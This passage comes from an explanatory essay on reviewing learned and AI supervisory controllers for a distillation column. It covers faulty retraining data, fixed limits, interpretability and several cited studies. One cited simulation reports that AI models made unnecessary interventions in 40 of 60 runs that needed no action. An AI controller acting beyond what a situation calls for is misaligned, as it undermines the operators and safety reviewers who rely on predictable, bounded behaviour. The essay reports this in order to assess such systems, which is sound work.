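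Automatic retraining can also train a model on faulty data. During the frozen-analyser fault, steam fell for 40 minutes while the reading stayed the same. A model retrained on those minutes would predict that steam has no effect on butane, and it would still predict this after a technician repaired the analyser. Engineers have to remove such periods from the data before training.

A reviewer can compare two linear models of the column by their four gains and timing. Weights are a less reliable basis for comparing neural networks, because two networks may behave alike even if every weight differs, while a small difference in weights may change how the controller behaves in part of the operating range. The practical check is to run the old and new versions through a fixed set of test conditions that includes every fault on the worksheet. The team could then ask for an explanation wherever the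 steam request differs by more than, say, 0.2 t/h. This is an inference from ordinary software testing, not published practice for process plants.

### One more supervisory controller?

One view of the precedent is that a learned controller is another program writing setpoints inside limits that a team has already reviewed. This view holds well for the column's pressure. At every corner of those limits, the pressure settles below the 1,100 kPa trip, even in hot weather. With a rate limit in the base control system, even a program that chose steam flows at random would therefore not trip the column in normal operation.

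It doesn't work for butane, because the clamps allow 2.0% and there is no trip. The plant could add the moving minimum, but a richer feed would still take butane to 1.25%. To cover the richer feed, the minimum would have to rise by 1 t/h, from 10.4 to 11.4 t/h at the lowest reflux. The predictive controller's saving over the operators' 12 t/h would then fall from 1.6 t/h to at most 0.6. Limits that are safe for any controller can therefore remove most of the benefit of installing a better one.

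The simulated plant in *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* gives this view mixed support. With only its basic loops, the plant tripped in 15 of 39 runs. Under the best-performing setting of the main AI model it tripped in none, but that was also true with all the checks switched off, so the limits can't take the credit. A full set of conventional controls also prevented every trip, and produced about 12% more. Across all the AI models, 40 of 60 runs that needed no action had at least one unnecessary intervention. (The models were Claude Sonnet-5, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so stronger ones may do better.)

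The opposing view is that the review worked only because people could read the controller's model. Leveson and Stephanopoulos argue that older plants were "intellectually manageable", meaning engineers could anticipate how the parts would interact, and that accidents increasingly come from interactions between working parts. Rosenthal writes that "an unaudited black box" will not pass a HAZOP conversation. The frozen analyser case supports this view. The team could trace the fault through the linear controller on paper, from the stuck reading to 1.8% butane, but with a learned rule it would have to run the program, and each run covers only one starting condition.

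Much of what the review team read was about the plant. The team found the conflict with the feed heater's controller from the effects of steam at the reboiler and the heater, and those effects would be the same if a neural network controlled the column. Large predictive controllers are also hard to read, especially if they use weights instead of a ranking.

A readable model is not always better. *Mechanism-Guided Residual Lifting and Control Consistent Modeling for Pneumatic Drying Processes* (2025) compares models used in a predictive controller for a simulated dryer, over 1,000 steps with changing targets and unmeasured disturbances.

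| Model in the controller | Constraint violations |
| --- | --- |
| Physical equations fitted to data | 12.5% |
| Neural network alone | 7.8% |
| Physics-guided learned model | 1.2% |

The physical equations would have been easiest for a team to review, but the controller that used them broke its limits more often than the one with the neural network.

Complexity makes controllers harder to check. *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2025) compares conventional and reinforcement-learning controllers for eight systems, including a chemical reactor. The design diagrams of the learned versions had on average 25.7% more functional blocks and 20.5% more connections. These figures probably understate the added complexity a reviewer faces, because a diagram can show a whole neural network as one block.

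Some designs keep what the controller learns readable. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) uses learning only to choose the numbers in an ordinary operating recipe and its simple control loops. On the column, a program could learn how much steam to add per tonne of reflux and how much margin to keep for a rich feed. The hazard team would then review two numbers, which an operator could check against the steam flow on the screen.
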